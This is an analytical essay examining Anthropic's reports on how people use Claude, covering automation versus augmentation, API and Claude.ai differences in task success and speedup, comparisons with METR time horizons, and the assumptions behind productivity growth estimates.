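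A small change in how Claude classified conversations would have reversed augmentation's lead. Judging by the February data, task iteration made up roughly a quarter of Claude.ai conversations. If Claude had classified a fifth of those as feedback loops instead, automation would have led in November, 50% to 47%.

Experience with Claude can't explain much of the reversal. In February, people who had signed up at least six months earlier used the directive pattern in 29.4% of conversations, compared with 38.1% for newer users, according to Business Data Solutions. Anthropic notes that this counts against its earlier idea that experienced users automate more. But about 80% of Claude.ai use would have had to shift from newer to longer-standing users in three months for this 8.7-point gap to produce a 7-point fall.

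Anthropic still sees a slow trend toward automation, because automation's share was 45% in November 2025, up from 41% in January 2025. By February 2026, the increase since January 2025 had shrunk to 3 points. Anthropic changed its classifier more than once during those 13 months, so I would not base a forecast on this trend.

### Automated work that leaves Claude little to decide

Claude rates autonomy from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Autonomy and automation can occur in any combination. For example, a request to translate a paragraph into French is highly automated but gives Claude little autonomy.

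| | Claude decides little | Claude decides a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Translate this paragraph into French | Build a website for my bakery |
| Augmentation | Work through a tax calculation with me | Design a board game with me |

This explains how API use could be far more automated than Claude.ai use in November even though Anthropic reports that Claude.ai users gave Claude more autonomy on average. The Claude.ai average was 3.38, according to Business Data Solutions.

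The firm that sorts its email through the API shows how both can be true. Nobody replies to Claude's answers, so each record is directive. But the firm's developer has already chosen the three labels and written instructions for the awkward cases, so Claude only has to pick a label. Someone who asks Claude.ai for a week's itinerary in Lisbon may go back and forth with Claude for half an hour and still let it choose the neighborhoods, restaurants and order of the days.

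Businesses may specify much of their automated work so tightly that Claude has few decisions left to make. A high automation share therefore doesn't mean that they trust Claude with important decisions.

### Do businesses delegate more than consumers?

Automation was about 30 percentage points higher on the API than on Claude.ai in November. To conclude from this that businesses delegate more than consumers, one has to accept three premises:

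1. The API sample stands for businesses and the Claude.ai sample for consumers.
2. The automation label means the same thing in both samples.
3. The gap does not arise because the two channels handle different tasks.

Claude.ai and API use correspond only loosely to consumer and business use, because much Claude.ai use is for work and the sample excludes employees on Team and Enterprise plans.

One way around this would be to compare work and personal use within Claude.ai. Anthropic's documentation for the January data lists tables that break down the five patterns by task and by request cluster, but none that does so by purpose. Researchers could still compare tasks that are mostly work with tasks that are mostly personal.

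In the February data, long-standing users used Claude.ai for work more often than newer users did (48.9% of conversations against 41.6%), yet they used the directive pattern less. The groups differ in other ways too, but this comparison gives no sign that people delegate more in a chat window just because they are working.

### What a single request can show

The email sorter's exchange consists of one request and one answer, so "directive" describes it well. The label is less reliable when a record is part of a longer session. If the classifier is given only that part, a request from the middle of a long collaboration can look like a fully delegated task.

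The size of this effect depends on whether the classifier sees the earlier messages. The table below splits 100 Claude.ai conversations, with roughly November's mix of patterns, into API-style records. It assumes one request in each directive or unclassified conversation and five in each of the others.

| Pattern of the whole conversation | Conversations | Records | Labeled automation, without earlier messages | Labeled automation, with earlier messages |
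|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Feedback loop | 13 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Task iteration | 25 | 125 | 125 | 25 |
| Learning | 22 | 110 | 0 | 0 |
| Validation | 5 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| No pattern | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 360 | 222 (62%) | 122 (34%) |

45% of these conversations count as automation when each is classified as a whole. If they are split into standalone pieces, 62% of the resulting records count as automation, because each step of a task iteration then looks like a separate instruction. This would account for 17 points of the 30-percentage-point gap between the channels.

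When the earlier messages are visible, only the opening request of each task iteration looks like an order. The automation share then falls to 34%, because a long collaboration produces many records and a directive conversation produces only one. In that case, the record format would understate the API's delegation.

Anthropic could also settle this question by splitting Claude.ai conversations into single turns and having Claude label each turn's pattern twice, once alone and once with the earlier turns included. Long conversations should supply more turns than short ones, as long API sessions do. Splitting could explain the whole gap if about 75% of the turns were labeled automation under the conditions Anthropic uses for the API, but almost none of it if the share stayed near 45%.

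Even then, the label would not reflect human work done outside the record. A developer may spend a month revising the email sorter's instructions, testing them on old messages and correcting mistakes. Despite that iteration, each of the 5,000 emails sorted per day afterward counts as directive. An employee may also check a sample of the results every Friday, which does not appear in the API records.

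### The same task in both channels

Differences in the mix of tasks probably explain only a small part of the gap in automation between the API and Claude.ai. The combined share of coding and office work was 23 percentage points higher in API use than in Claude.ai use. Even if people always automated those two kinds of work and never automated the work that took their place on Claude.ai, the resulting gap would be 23 points. If the automation rates for the two sets of work differed by a more realistic 30 points, the gap would be about 7 points. Differences between tasks within each occupational group could add to this.

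In the August data, Appel and colleagues found that automation was more common than augmentation in 97% of tasks on the API, but in only 47% of tasks on Claude.ai. So the API's higher rate of automation does not depend on a few heavily automated tasks such as debugging.

The comparison is coarse, though. A task that is 51% automated counts the same as one that is 99% automated, and a rare task counts as much as a common one. Appel and colleagues also treated any share hidden for privacy as zero. Suppose a task has 16 directive records, 12 of task iteration and 12 of learning. With a minimum of 15 records per cell, only the directive records remain visible, so the task appears dominated by automation even though 60% of its records were augmentation.

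The January files allow a better version, because they give the share of each pattern within each task for both channels. For task *t*, let *s* be its share of a channel's use and *r* its automation rate there, with A for the API and C for Claude.ai. The gap then splits into two sums:

gap = Σ (*s*ᴬₜ − *s*ᶜₜ) *r*ᶜₜ + Σ *s*ᴬₜ (*r*ᴬₜ − *r*ᶜₜ).

The left-hand sum is the part due to the mix of tasks, and the right-hand sum is the part due to people handling the same task differently. Appel and colleagues used a similar adjustment to compare countries and found that those with less Claude use per person automated more, even after allowing for their mix of tasks. A comparison of the two channels could sensibly start with tasks that have at least 1,000 records in each, where the privacy minimum hides little.

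A same-task comparison would still include the effect of splitting up sessions, but the individual patterns could help separate that effect from a difference in how people use Claude. A request for an explanation looks like learning with or without the surrounding conversation. If splitting sessions were the main cause of the gap, task iteration would make up a smaller share of each task on the API, while learning's share would stay about the same. If learning's share also fell, API customers would probably be using Claude differently for the same work.

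The August totals suggest a real difference. The three augmentation patterns together made up 12% of API records, while learning alone was more than a fifth of Claude.ai conversations in February. Part of that gap must come from students using Claude.ai, which is why the comparison within tasks matters.

The evidence so far supports the claim that software calling Claude usually hands over one well-defined task at a time. It doesn't establish that a business would delegate more than a consumer with the same task and product.

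### The fall in API automation in February 2026

In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic reported that automation in the API data had "decreased sharply" since November, while augmentation had risen only slightly. The main text gives no percentage for the decrease and refers readers to a chart in the appendix.

Together, those descriptions imply that more API records fit neither group. For example, if automation had fallen from 75% to 60% and augmentation had risen by 3 points, the share in neither group would have grown by 12 points. Such a change would more likely reflect traffic that the five patterns describe badly than customers choosing to collaborate.

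Claude Code, which made up much of the API sample by February, is a likely source of such traffic. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, found that a typical session had about four turns and that each user prompt led to around ten actions by Claude. Most actions therefore follow the result of Claude's previous action, such as the contents of a file, with no new message from the user. A classifier given only one of those steps would have trouble identifying any pattern of collaboration.

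Enough Claude Code traffic could sharply lower the automation share by itself. If Claude Code supplied 40% of the records and Claude labeled 40% of those as automation, the overall share would drop from 75% to 61% without any change in the rest of the API traffic.

Anthropic doesn't connect the fall to Claude Code in the main text, and the fall could have other causes, such as a change in how the classifier treats API records. The June edition separates Claude Code from other API traffic. If automation in that other traffic is still near 75%, Claude Code probably caused most of the fall.

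### Delegation in Claude Code

Claude Code shows more delegation than chat when counted by session. In the June edition, Anthropic found that autonomy on the five-point scale averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork conversations. It was higher for 26 of the 31 kinds of output Anthropic compared. For scripts and code snippets, the difference was 0.53 points.

About two-thirds of the 0.37 points came from people delegating the same tasks further, as with the blog posts that took 13 rounds in chat and one prompt in Claude Code. The rest came from differences in what people were making. This is better evidence about delegation than the November contrast because Anthropic compared whole sessions on both sides and accounted for what was being made.

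The choice of model explains at most some of the difference. Opus, Anthropic's more capable class of model, ran in 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. Among Sonnet sessions, autonomy was still 0.26 points higher in Claude Code. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model.

Differences between users may matter too, since someone who wants to hand over a whole job has a reason to choose Claude Code. Anthropic's linked survey includes sessions from the same respondents across several products. Comparing each person's chats with their Claude Code sessions would control for many of these differences.

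People can give Claude more autonomy and still keep some kinds of decisions for themselves. In the study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic had Claude list the important decisions in each session and attribute each one to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of those about how to do it. The study covers only interactive sessions, and the division could be quite different when Claude Code runs without a person present.

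Skilled users also gave Claude more to do at a time. Each prompt from someone whom Claude rated an expert at the task led Claude to take about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. On Claude.ai, long-standing users were less likely to use the directive pattern. These results are compatible because the directive label depends on how little a person goes back and forth with Claude, not on how much Claude does after each prompt.

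If the November API sample included Claude Code, counting each call separately may have lowered the API's autonomy scores, because a single call may only open a file even when the whole session involves many decisions. The API's low average could therefore come partly from sessions in which people had delegated a great deal.

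## Task length, speed and success

API requests leave Claude fewer decisions on average than Claude.ai conversations do, and by Claude's estimates they cover less work. Claude still judged fewer of them successful.

| Average, November 2025 | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only time | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Time with AI | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Task success | 67% | 49% |
| Human-only time divided by time with AI | About 12 | About 20 |
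| Time saved per record | 2 hours 51 minutes | 1 hour 37 minutes |

The last two rows follow from the averages Anthropic reports. The API has the higher ratio, but a Claude.ai conversation saves more time because it covers more work. The API's "5 minutes" is rounded and could be from 4.5 to 5.5, so its ratio could be from 18 to 23.

Because some API records are single steps of longer jobs, the ratio is easier to compare across the channels than the durations are.

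In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic reported that the Claude.ai figure for human-only time had barely changed, falling by about 2 minutes, or 1%, even though newer users were bringing simpler questions.

### Two ways to average a speedup

A speedup is the time a task takes a human alone divided by the time it takes with AI, so a one-hour task that takes ten minutes with AI has a speedup of 6. Anthropic calculates a speedup for each O*NET task and, for this analysis, uses only tasks that appear in at least 100 conversations. The average of those speedups can differ from 12 or 20.

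Suppose a report takes ten hours without Claude and 30 minutes with it, while an email takes ten minutes without Claude and five with it. The speedups are 20 and 2, which average 11. But the two jobs together fall from 610 minutes to 35, a speedup of about 17. This second figure is the ratio of the average times. It is higher because it gives more weight to jobs that take longer with Claude, and the report takes six times as long with Claude as the email does.

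The average speedup is also very sensitive to tiny tasks. If sorting an email takes a person one minute alone and Claude estimates that it takes three seconds with AI, the speedup is 20-fold, even though AI saves only 57 seconds. The API is probably used for a lot of work like this.

### Speedup, schooling and failure

On Claude.ai, the average speedup was 9 times for tasks whose prompts took 12 years of schooling to understand, and 12 times for those that took 16 years. API speedups were higher at every level of schooling. Anthropic suggests this could be because the API records are single-turn and because customers choose API tasks that suit automation.

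The speedup probably rises with schooling mostly because the estimates of human-only time rise. Claude estimated that software requests on Claude.ai would take a person 3.3 hours alone and personal ones 1.8 hours, but that both would take about 15 minutes with AI. The speedups are therefore about 13 and 7 times, and the whole difference comes from the human-only estimates. Claude tended to overestimate the time needed for short software jobs and underestimate it for long ones, so the true rise could be steeper.

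More complex tasks succeeded less often. Claude judged 70% of Claude.ai tasks requiring less than a high school education successful, compared with 66% of those requiring a college degree. Anthropic found that complex tasks still had larger speedups after it either excluded tasks with low success rates or multiplied speedups by success rates.

Multiplying in this way somewhat understates the time a failure can waste. Someone who has to redo a failed job from scratch spends the full time it takes to do the job alone, on top of the time already spent with Claude. If *s* is the speedup and *p* the chance of success, a job that takes one hour alone then takes 1/*s* + (1 − *p*) hours on average.

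| | Speedup | Success | Speedup if people redo every failure alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai, high school level | 9 | 70% | 2.4 |
| Claude.ai, college level | 12 | 66% | 2.4 |
| Claude.ai, ratio of averages | 12 | 67% | 2.4 |
| API, ratio of averages | 20 | 49% | 1.8 |

The first row uses the success rate for tasks below high school level, so its figure is slightly too high. By this calculation, complex tasks no longer have an advantage, and the API falls behind Claude.ai. Raising the speedup from 12 to 20 saves only two more minutes on a one-hour job, whereas a failure loses the whole hour.

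The assumption is harsh, because a draft that Claude labels unsuccessful may still be useful, and an API record labeled unsuccessful may be one step of a job that eventually works. The true effect of failure lies somewhere between the two methods' estimates. Where it lies matters because Anthropic's finding about complex tasks holds under only one of them.

### A line through task averages

Anthropic also plotted success against task length. For each O*NET task in each channel, it calculated the average human-only time and the share of records that Claude judged successful. It then sorted the tasks by length into 20 equal groups, plotted only the group averages, and added a linear regression line.

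On the API, the success rate falls from around 60% for tasks under an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more, and the trend line crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, the success rate falls much more slowly, and the trend line would reach 50% at about 19 hours if extended.

The plot is decent evidence that Claude succeeds less often at kinds of work that take people longer, and that the decline is steeper on the API. The two crossing points are much less certain.

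The task length at which API success falls to 50%, 3.5 hours, seems to depend on how Anthropic weighted the records. The fitted line for the API falls by about 3 percentage points an hour, which puts success at about 56% for tasks of 1.7 hours. But API records averaged 1.7 hours, and only 49% of them succeeded. A regression line that weighted every record equally would pass through those two averages. With the same slope, it would cross 50% at about 1.4 hours.

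The likely explanation is that the plot counts each O*NET task once, regardless of how many requests it received, and leaves out tasks with fewer than 100 requests. Debugging made up a tenth of all API records but would count as only one task in the plot. If so, common API tasks succeed less often than rare ones of similar length, and the 3.5-hour figure describes the average O*NET task better than the average request.

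The Claude.ai figure depends on how success changes beyond the range of the data. Suppose success were 69% for one-hour tasks and 66% for four-hour tasks, which are invented numbers close to Anthropic's. If success fell in a straight line, it would lose one point an hour and reach 50% at 20 hours. If it instead lost 1.5 points each time the task length doubled, it would reach 50% at about 6,500 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. Both curves fit the two points exactly. A straight line also can't continue indefinitely, because the API's would fall below zero after around 19 hours.

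Small errors in Claude's grading would also shift both figures. If Claude overstated success by 5 percentage points at every task length, the corrected API crossing point would fall from 3.5 hours to 2, and the Claude.ai one from 19 hours to about 14.

Finally, each task's average can cover requests of very different lengths. For example, a task with 90 one-hour requests and ten 41-hour requests averages five hours. If Claude succeeded on half of the short requests and none of the long ones, the plot would show a five-hour task with 45% success, even though no request was for five hours of work.

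### METR's time horizon

Anthropic compares its crossing points with the "time horizon", a measure that Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced in 2025. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes to do it, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. It does not measure how long the model can run. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

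METR starts with a fixed set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. An AI agent with software tools then attempts every task several times, usually with automatic scoring. To these results METR fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

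*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length, *h* is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls. If *h* is two hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Unlike Anthropic's line, the curve can never fall below zero or rise above 100%.

In January, Anthropic reported METR's estimates as 2 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in its sample, and about 5 hours for Opus 4.5.

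Both figures are now out of date. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the models had nearly exhausted the benchmark. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week would be 20 times the figure for Sonnet 4.5, but the two numbers come from different tests because METR has since added much longer tasks.

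METR also added more open-ended work, on which the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations and METR's staff considered none of those they produced useful. This matters for comparisons with Claude.ai, where many requests have no answer that a program could check.

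Even METR's horizons, which rest on controlled trials, depend heavily on the fitted curve. In a March note, METR (2026) recalculated the horizon for Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved the model's results. A few failures on easy tasks had made the original curve shallow. Without them, the curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Leaving out the publicly available tasks had a larger effect, reducing the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes.

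The assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time is also questionable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models with a more flexible curve. In this fit, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

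METR's estimates of growth seem more reliable than its estimates of individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Anthropic's crossing points do not yet have a comparable series of measurements over time. Anthropic said in January that it would track the measure, but the main text of the March edition contains no new figures.

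### Assigned tasks and chosen tasks

Anthropic's estimates of 3.5 and 19 hours are both longer than METR's 2 hours for the same model. Anthropic gives two main reasons in its summary: users can break a complex job into steps and make corrections along the way, and they bring tasks they expect Claude to do successfully.

People's choice of tasks can have a large effect, for example, when they have 100 six-hour jobs and can partly tell which ones Claude can do.

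| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs Claude can do, out of 100 | 30 | 60 |
| Of those, jobs people bring | 24 | 54 |
| Jobs people bring that Claude can't do | 16 | 36 |
| Success rate in the usage data | 60% | 60% |
| Success rate if a tester assigns all 100 | 30% | 60% |

The newer model can do twice as many jobs, but the usage data show no improvement, because people now attempt more ambitious ones. Anthropic acknowledges this and says better models would not necessarily do better in its plot. A rising or flat crossing point in a later edition would therefore be hard to interpret.

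People probably choose tasks differently on the two channels. A developer deciding whether to send 5,000 emails a day through the API has a strong reason to test a few hundred first, while someone on Claude.ai can try a request and abandon it after a minute if the answer is bad. All else equal, this difference should make success higher on the API, so it can't explain why Claude.ai does better.

The two organizations also measure task length differently. METR's professionals start each task without background knowledge, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Anthropic has Claude assume a professional who already knows the context. The same job should therefore take less time by Anthropic's measure, so the real gap between 2 hours and 3.5 hours would be wider than it looks.

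A METR agent can take many steps, run its code and read the error messages before it submits anything, while a typical API record contains one answer. METR's tasks are also mostly technical, whereas the plot for Claude.ai includes tasks as varied as debugging and meal planning.

Studies of real work can also produce shorter horizons than METR's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google had released on their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the difference to real work being messier than benchmark tasks.

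Anthropic's data point in the opposite direction, seemingly in part because people on Claude.ai stay involved in the work and Claude gets credit for what they achieve together. To the extent that the 19-hour figure is meaningful, it is a time horizon for a person working with Claude.

### Why success was lower on the API

The 18-point gap in success has several possible causes, and the published figures can test some of them roughly.

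Anthropic suggests that Claude.ai users can clarify and correct until they get what they want. If each try succeeded 49% of the time, independently of the others, two tries would produce at least one success in 1 − 0.51² = 74% of cases, more than Claude.ai's 67%. On that assumption, a modest amount of correction could close the gap.

Repeated tries at a task are unlikely to be independent, because whatever made Claude fail the first time is often still there the second time. In METR's tests of GPT-5, for example, on tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its overall chance of succeeding at least once would be about 50% with one try and 58% with two, and could not exceed 67% with any number of tries.

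However, METR's repeated tries each start from scratch, while a user's correction usually adds information. If Claude failed because it didn't know which version of a program the user had, telling it could turn a certain failure into a likely success. Corrections may therefore work better than retries from scratch. But people can also add new requests during a long conversation, any of which Claude might get wrong, so more turns don't always help.

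The second possible explanation is that Claude marks fragments of unfinished work as failures. Suppose whole tasks on the API succeeded 67% of the time, as on Claude.ai, but Claude labeled only 20% of fragments successful. Fragments would then need to make up about 38% of API records to bring the average down to 49%. That share is high for November, but possible if coding tools supplied much of the traffic. If this explanation is right, measured success on the API should have fallen by February, when Claude Code's share had grown, unless better models made up for it.

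Task length doesn't help distinguish between these two explanations, because the gap would widen on longer tasks under either one. A rough extension of Anthropic's fitted lines puts Claude.ai's lead at about 10 points for tasks under an hour and 20 points for five-hour tasks. Corrections should matter more on long jobs, but software is also more likely to split long jobs into fragments.

Differences in subject matter seem to explain very little of the gap in success between Claude.ai and the API. Claude judged 61% of the software requests in Claude.ai's large coding cluster successful. If that rate applied to all coding on Claude.ai, everything else would have succeeded about 70% of the time. Raising the share of coding from Claude.ai's 36% to the API's 52% would then lower the overall success rate by only about 1.5 points. API tasks were also shorter, which should have raised their success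 rate by about the same amount. Differences between tasks within coding or office work could still matter, and comparing the same O*NET tasks in both channels would show how much.

The choice of model might matter more. Anthropic found in February that API customers varied their choice of model by task more than Claude.ai users did. For each extra $10 in the hourly wage associated with a task, use of Opus, the most capable class, rose by 2.8 percentage points on the API and 1.5 points among paying Claude.ai users. Customers who save money by sending simple jobs to smaller models may accept more failures. Anthropic doesn't break down November's success rates by model.

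Claude also graded its own work in both samples. If it was equally lenient in both, both success rates are too high, but the gap between them stays about the same. The gap would change only if Claude graded whole conversations more strictly or more leniently than single records, and either is possible.

Corrections and fragments are the most likely main causes, but nothing Anthropic has published divides the 18 points between them.

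### Longer-standing users succeed more often

The same model's success rate can also depend on who is using it. In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic found that conversations with people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed than conversations with other users.

They might have brought easier tasks, so Anthropic compared users within the same O*NET task and the same narrow cluster of requests, such as financial analysis of particular companies. The difference shrank to about 3 points. When Anthropic also controlled for the model, the purpose of the conversation and the country, it was about 4 points.

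One explanation is that people learn to use Claude better, for instance by giving it more context or noticing sooner when it has misunderstood. People who had used Claude for longer also went back and forth with it more, which fits the idea that correcting it helps.

Another explanation is that people who get poor results leave. Suppose 100 people sign up, half of whom succeed in 75% of their conversations and half in 55%, for an average of 65%. Six months later, 10 of the first group and 30 of the second have quit. If the remaining 60 all use Claude equally often, they succeed in about 68% of their conversations, although nobody has improved. The difference of about 3 points is close to what Anthropic found after its controls.

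Early users may also have been more technical from the start, and controlling for the task doesn't remove that difference. A programmer and a beginner can both ask Claude to fix a bug, but the programmer is more likely to paste in the relevant error message. Anthropic acknowledges both problems and expects to separate their effects from those of learning as it collects more data. The obvious way would be to follow the same accounts over time, including those of people who left.

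Whichever explanation is right, the success rate depends on users' skill as well as on the model. On the API, much of that skill is needed from the developer who writes the instructions. A developer who explains a task badly may lower the success of thousands of records before anyone notices, while a Claude.ai user who does so usually spoils one conversation and can try again.

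## What the comparison implies for productivity and jobs

A speedup on one task affects the economy only in proportion to the paid time people spend on that task. Anthropic therefore combined Claude's speedups with wage data to estimate how much faster US labor productivity, or output per hour worked, could grow if AI use became widespread. The January estimate was an extra 1.8 percentage points a year for ten years, for both consumer and API use.

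### From task speedups to a national figure

The calculation uses Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. *AI Economics* (2026), a comparison of two teams' estimates, describes it as an accounting framework that turns observations about tasks into a number for the whole economy. In Anthropic's version, if *w* is a task's share of all wages and *s* is its speedup,

productivity gain = Σ *w*ₜ ln(*s*ₜ).

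Suppose a country's workers do only two tasks: drafting documents, which accounts for 20% of all wages, and caring for patients, which accounts for 80%. Claude makes drafting five times as fast but doesn't speed up caring for patients. The gain in log productivity is 0.2 × ln 5 + 0.8 × ln 1 = 0.32, or about 38% more output per hour. Because of the logarithm, each further speedup adds less. Making drafting ten times as fast instead of five would add only another 0.14.

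Anthropic assumes a one-time productivity gain that is spread over a decade and brings extra business investment. An additional 1.8 percentage points of growth a year would leave productivity about 20% higher after ten years than otherwise. In its November 2025 research note, Anthropic estimated that Claude cut the time for a task by about 80%, a fivefold speedup. If every affected task sped up by that much, those tasks would need to account for about 11% of wages to add 1.8 points a year.

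The API's tasks had larger speedups but covered a narrower range of work, and these two differences roughly cancel out. The speedups, measured as ratios of average times, were about 12 on Claude.ai and 20 on the API, with logarithms of 2.5 and 3.0. The API's tasks could therefore account for 17% less of the country's wages and still give the same total productivity gain. This check is rough because it uses averages, while Anthropic adds up the tasks one by one.

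In both estimates, the number of requests only determines whether a task counts. If it does, Anthropic applies the speedup to all the time that US workers spend on it. The estimates therefore don't measure what consumers and businesses have each contributed so far. Adding the two together would count debugging and many other tasks twice.

### Allowing for failures

Anthropic accounted for Claude's failures by multiplying each task's time saving, measured in logarithms, by the task's success rate. This lowered the estimated increase in annual productivity growth to 1.2 percentage points for Claude.ai and 1.0 for the API. According to Anthropic, even the extra 1.0 point would make US productivity grow as fast as it did around the turn of the century, from the late 1990s into the early 2000s.

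The API's average success rate of 49% would have reduced 1.8 to about 0.9, so the tasks in this calculation must succeed somewhat more often, around 56% of the time. This is probably because the calculation weights tasks only by their wages, so common API tasks, which seem to fail more than rare ones, get no extra weight for being common.

Anthropic justifies multiplying by the success rate by arguing that workers may use Claude only for the parts of a task it does well, so the rate would represent the share of the task that speeds up. If people instead had to redo every failed job from scratch, I estimate the figures would be roughly 0.6 points for Claude.ai and 0.3 to 0.4 for the API. This estimate treats every task as average, but it suggests that the API's result depends more on what happens after a failure.

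### Slow tasks that hold back fast ones

*AI Economics* points out that a lawyer who drafts twice as fast still has to meet clients and wait for court dates. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Alex Imas makes the same argument about software developers, who still have to attend meetings and wait for colleagues to review their code. He adds that tasks done without AI may even take longer if nobody has adapted them to work with AI output.

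Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one task can replace another. When σ is below 1, tasks complement each other and the slow ones become bottlenecks. When σ is above 1, workers can gain by specializing in the tasks AI speeds up most. The simple form of Hulten's theorem above corresponds to σ = 1.

For other values, Anthropic calculates a combined speedup for each occupation. If *θ* is the share of working time that a task takes,

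occupation speedup = (Σ *θ*ₜ *s*ₜ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

It then applies Hulten's theorem to the occupations. Tasks with no observed speedup stay as they were.

The API estimates are more sensitive to σ because API use is concentrated in fewer tasks and occupations. The table compares two invented jobs. In the first, Claude makes a fifth of the work five times as fast. In the second, it makes a tenth of the work 25 times as fast.

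| Elasticity (σ) | Output gain, broad use: 20% of work, 5 times as fast | Output gain, narrow use: 10% of work, 25 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19% | 11% |
| 1 | 38% | 38% |
| 1.5 | 49% | 70% |

The jobs gain equally at σ = 1. When σ is below 1, tasks bottleneck one another, and the narrow job gains less because 90% of it hasn't changed. When σ is above 1, tasks substitute easily for one another, and the narrow job gains more because the worker can do more of the part that became much faster.

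Anthropic's results show the same pattern for both channels. Anthropic gives the unadjusted results for 0.5 and 1.5 as ranges, but the API's greater sensitivity implies which end of each range belongs to which channel.

| Added productivity growth, points a year | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| σ = 1, adjusted for success | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| σ = 0.5, adjusted for success | 0.8 | 0.6 |
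| σ = 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The success adjustment matters much less at σ = 0.5, where it removes only about 0.1 points. If other tasks already limit a job's output, somewhat lower reliability on the tasks Claude speeds up makes little difference.

Anthropic doesn't estimate which value of σ is right. Its formula also holds fixed the hours a worker spends on each task. If the worker in the broad job could move the hours saved on one task to the others, the gain at σ = 0.5 would be 26% instead of 19%. The low estimates may therefore be somewhat too low for firms that can rearrange people's work.

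### A cut-off chosen to match

All of these figures count only tasks with at least 200 observations in a sample of one million, or 0.02% of the sample. Anthropic says in a footnote that it chose this cut-off to reproduce the 1.8 points from its November 2025 note. The January figure for Claude.ai therefore can't independently confirm the earlier one.

The earlier note used 100,000 conversations and required at least 15 per task, or 0.015%. The same percentage in January would have set the cut-off at 150, which would have included more tasks and almost certainly given a higher figure. The two samples also differed in other ways. For example, Claude's estimate of how long the average task takes without AI was about 90 minutes in the note and 3.1 hours in January. Anthropic chose the January cut-off to reproduce the figure of 1.8, which hid any effect such differences would have had on the total.

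If Anthropic had instead counted every task with at least 15 observations in the larger sample, the estimate would have been roughly 5 percentage points a year. Over a decade, that would raise productivity by about 63% instead of 20%. Anthropic calls the increase in the estimate "mechanical" because it comes from including many more tasks.

I don't think either cut-off is easy to defend. With the lower one, 15 conversations in a million are enough to credit AI with speeding up a task for every US worker who does it. With the higher one, a task with 199 conversations contributes nothing. The calculation needs the share of workers who would use AI for each task, which counts of Claude conversations don't provide.

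A further problem with the API is that ten coding sessions of 20 calls each are enough to reach 200 records. Anthropic also gives no API estimate at other cut-offs, so the channels might match only at this one.

### A much lower estimate from the same theorem

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu also used Hulten's theorem, but he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That is less than Anthropic's estimate for a single year. Unlike Anthropic's measure, total factor productivity leaves out growth from extra investment, but this explains only a small part of the gap.

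Most of the gap comes from the inputs. Acemoglu assumed that AI would affect about 5% of the economy's tasks within the decade and cut their labor costs by about 27%, a figure based on experiments. Claude's estimate of an 80% time saving is about five times as large on a logarithmic scale. The experiments have the advantage of measuring people who did the work without AI, whereas Claude has to estimate how long that work would take. But the experiments predate much better models, and Acemoglu's paper is now more than two years old.

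Claude's figures may also overstate the gain because people use Claude for some work they would not otherwise have done. Suppose a bakery owner asks Claude for a chart of her sales by hour. Making it by hand would have taken her six hours, so she would never have done it. The chart is probably worth less to her than six hours of her time. People also bring Claude the requests that suit it best, and Anthropic applies the speedup from those requests to all the other work under the same O*NET task.

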